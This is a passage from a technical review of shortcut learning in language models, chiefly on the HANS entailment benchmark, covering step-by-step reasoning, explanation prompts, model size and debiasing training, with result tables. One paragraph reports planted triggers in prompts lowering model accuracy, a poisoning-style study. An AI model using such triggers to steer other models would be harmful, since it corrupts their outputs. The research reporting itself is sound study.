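For the first five models the separation hardly changed. Reasoning seems to have moved their threshold toward "entailment" without making them worse at telling the two kinds of pairs apart. It made the last two models worse at this. The estimates are imprecise because accuracies near 100% depend on a handful of the 300 pairs with each label, so a difference of 0.3 means little. The calculation also doesn't show whether the threshold moved because of a label bias or because of the overlap shared by all HANS pairs. The models were not tested on ordinary NLI pairs in this experiment.

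There were exceptions. Reasoning raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on non-entailments from 39% to 46%. CodeLlama also gained on non-entailments but lost more on entailments. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9% on the two classes. A model that always gave the same label would average 50%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that written-out reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Models were prompted to think step by step, either without examples or with a few examples that GPT-4 had analysed. The figures here are for prompts without examples. One of the paper's main cases is Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose by 40.9 points. Averaged over the heuristics, its accuracy rose from 16% to 58% on non-entailments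 but fell from 98% to 55% on entailments, so overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. The model had stopped answering "entailment" to nearly everything and was now close to guessing. GPT-4 hardly changed on average, with accuracy of about 96% on entailments and 85% on non-entailments with or without step-by-step reasoning.

Mistral-7B did improve overall, from 68% to 75%, because it answered entailments better. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions, because in both, the largest effect of written-out reasoning on most models was to change how often they answered "entailment".

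### Examples with explanations, and newer models

Another approach puts an explanation next to each example in the prompt. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023), explanations written by ChatGPT raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 61.4% to 69.8% on seven NLI sets built to fool models, and from 71.9% to 75.5% on ordinary SNLI pairs.

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extended the idea in June 2025. For each example they had GPT-4o write the best case for every possible label, including the wrong ones. The model does the same for the new pair and then picks the label with the soundest argument. All prompts had eight examples from SNLI, and the scores average four draws of examples:

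| Model | HANS, answers only | HANS, one explanation | HANS, all labels explained | SNLI, answers only | SNLI, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 81.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 74.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 59.6% | 66.1% |

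Explaining every label gave the best HANS score for all five models, though GPT-4o gained less than a point and the weaker models gained most. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs for four of the five, by seven points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Honda and Oka suggest that the explanations pull the model away from the patterns of the examples, which lowers accuracy when the test pairs follow those patterns.

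These appear to be the most recent published HANS scores for prompted models, and they show only total accuracy. GPT-4o's 88% could mean 88% on both labels, or 100% on entailments and 76% on non-entailments. Progress over time is also hard to see, because differences in prompts affect scores about as much as a generation of models does. Averaged over both labels, GPT-4 scored 80.5% in Mueller and colleagues' test and about 91% with the three MNLI examples in the table near the start of this section. The only reasoning model in the table is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and there seem to be no published HANS results for the leading models of 2026.

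*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of 2026 models with a different shortcut. It started from a question that spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The short distance acts as a shortcut, as overlap does in NLI.

Researchers varied the distance of a trip that required a car from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the log-odds of "walk" in seven open-weight models. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. In every model the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations of at least 0.80, but the need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant 2 to 10 points of log-odds. The effects of distance and the car requirement therefore added together, like the terms in s(x), and whether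 the answer was right depended on which effect was larger at that distance. A fixed shift could correct the answer at 50 metres for the trip that required a car but make the answer to the coffee shop question wrong.

They also built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a word or so, such as moving a couch instead of a lamp, but have opposite right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got every scenario right when the hidden requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of cases where it did not. It ranked first of ten models on the requirement scenarios and fourth when both versions were counted. All ten models scored higher on the requirement scenarios alone. Reporting only non-entailed HANS pairs would similarly overstate the performance of a model that tends to answer "not entailed".

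### Size and training

The case for training over calibration begins with fine-tuned models. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned several models on MNLI for one pass over the data or for six, and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS:

| Model | Passes | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
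| BERT, base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT, base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT, large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa, large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

The largest model trained for longest nearly solved this part of HANS, while its MNLI accuracy barely changed. Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on overlap by the gap between the last two columns. With longer training, the smaller BERT's gap fell from 94 points to 19, but the average of its two accuracies rose only from about 50% to 53%. It had stopped following the heuristic without learning much to replace it. RoBERTa, by contrast, became more accurate on non-entailments with no loss on entailments, which no change of threshold could achieve.

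The evidence that this carries over to prompted models is weaker. PaLM and Flan-PaLM both have 540 billion parameters, but PaLM scored 60% on non-entailed HANS pairs and Flan-PaLM, which had extra training in following instructions, scored 39%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that size is not "a panacea" and that the training data and method explain more of the differences between models. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on non-entailments fell from 56% at 7 billion parameters to 24% at 13 billion and 3% at 70 billion. Without examples, the 70-billion version did slightly better than the 7-billion version, so the larger models may have picked up a bias from the examples more readily.

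The planted triggers in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* also hurt larger models more on film reviews, where the largest OPT model, with 13 billion parameters, lost 34 points and the smallest lost 22. But on product reviews with the same trigger, the smallest lost about 50 points and the largest lost less. On HANS, GPT-4 did far better than the small open models in every comparison. A larger model may parse grammar better and also pick up patterns in its examples sooner, so whether it does better on HANS would depend on the prompt.

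Training a model to avoid a shortcut works better than increasing size alone, but doesn't fully remove the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava searched MNLI automatically for shortcuts, then trained BERT alongside a model of them so that BERT had to learn what the shortcuts could not predict. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by less than a point. The HANS result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points across three training runs.

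Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tried stating in the training prompts that suggestions are only guesses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical cases, some with a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of those training cases and misleading in the test. Their method rewards the model for reaching the right diagnosis when the prompt tells it to treat suggestions as guesses, and penalises it for the same diagnosis when the prompt tells it to trust them. With misleading suggestions, the model trained this way was 45.2% accurate, compared with 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was 68.2% accurate on the same cases without a suggestion, so misleading suggestions still lowered its accuracy by 23 points.
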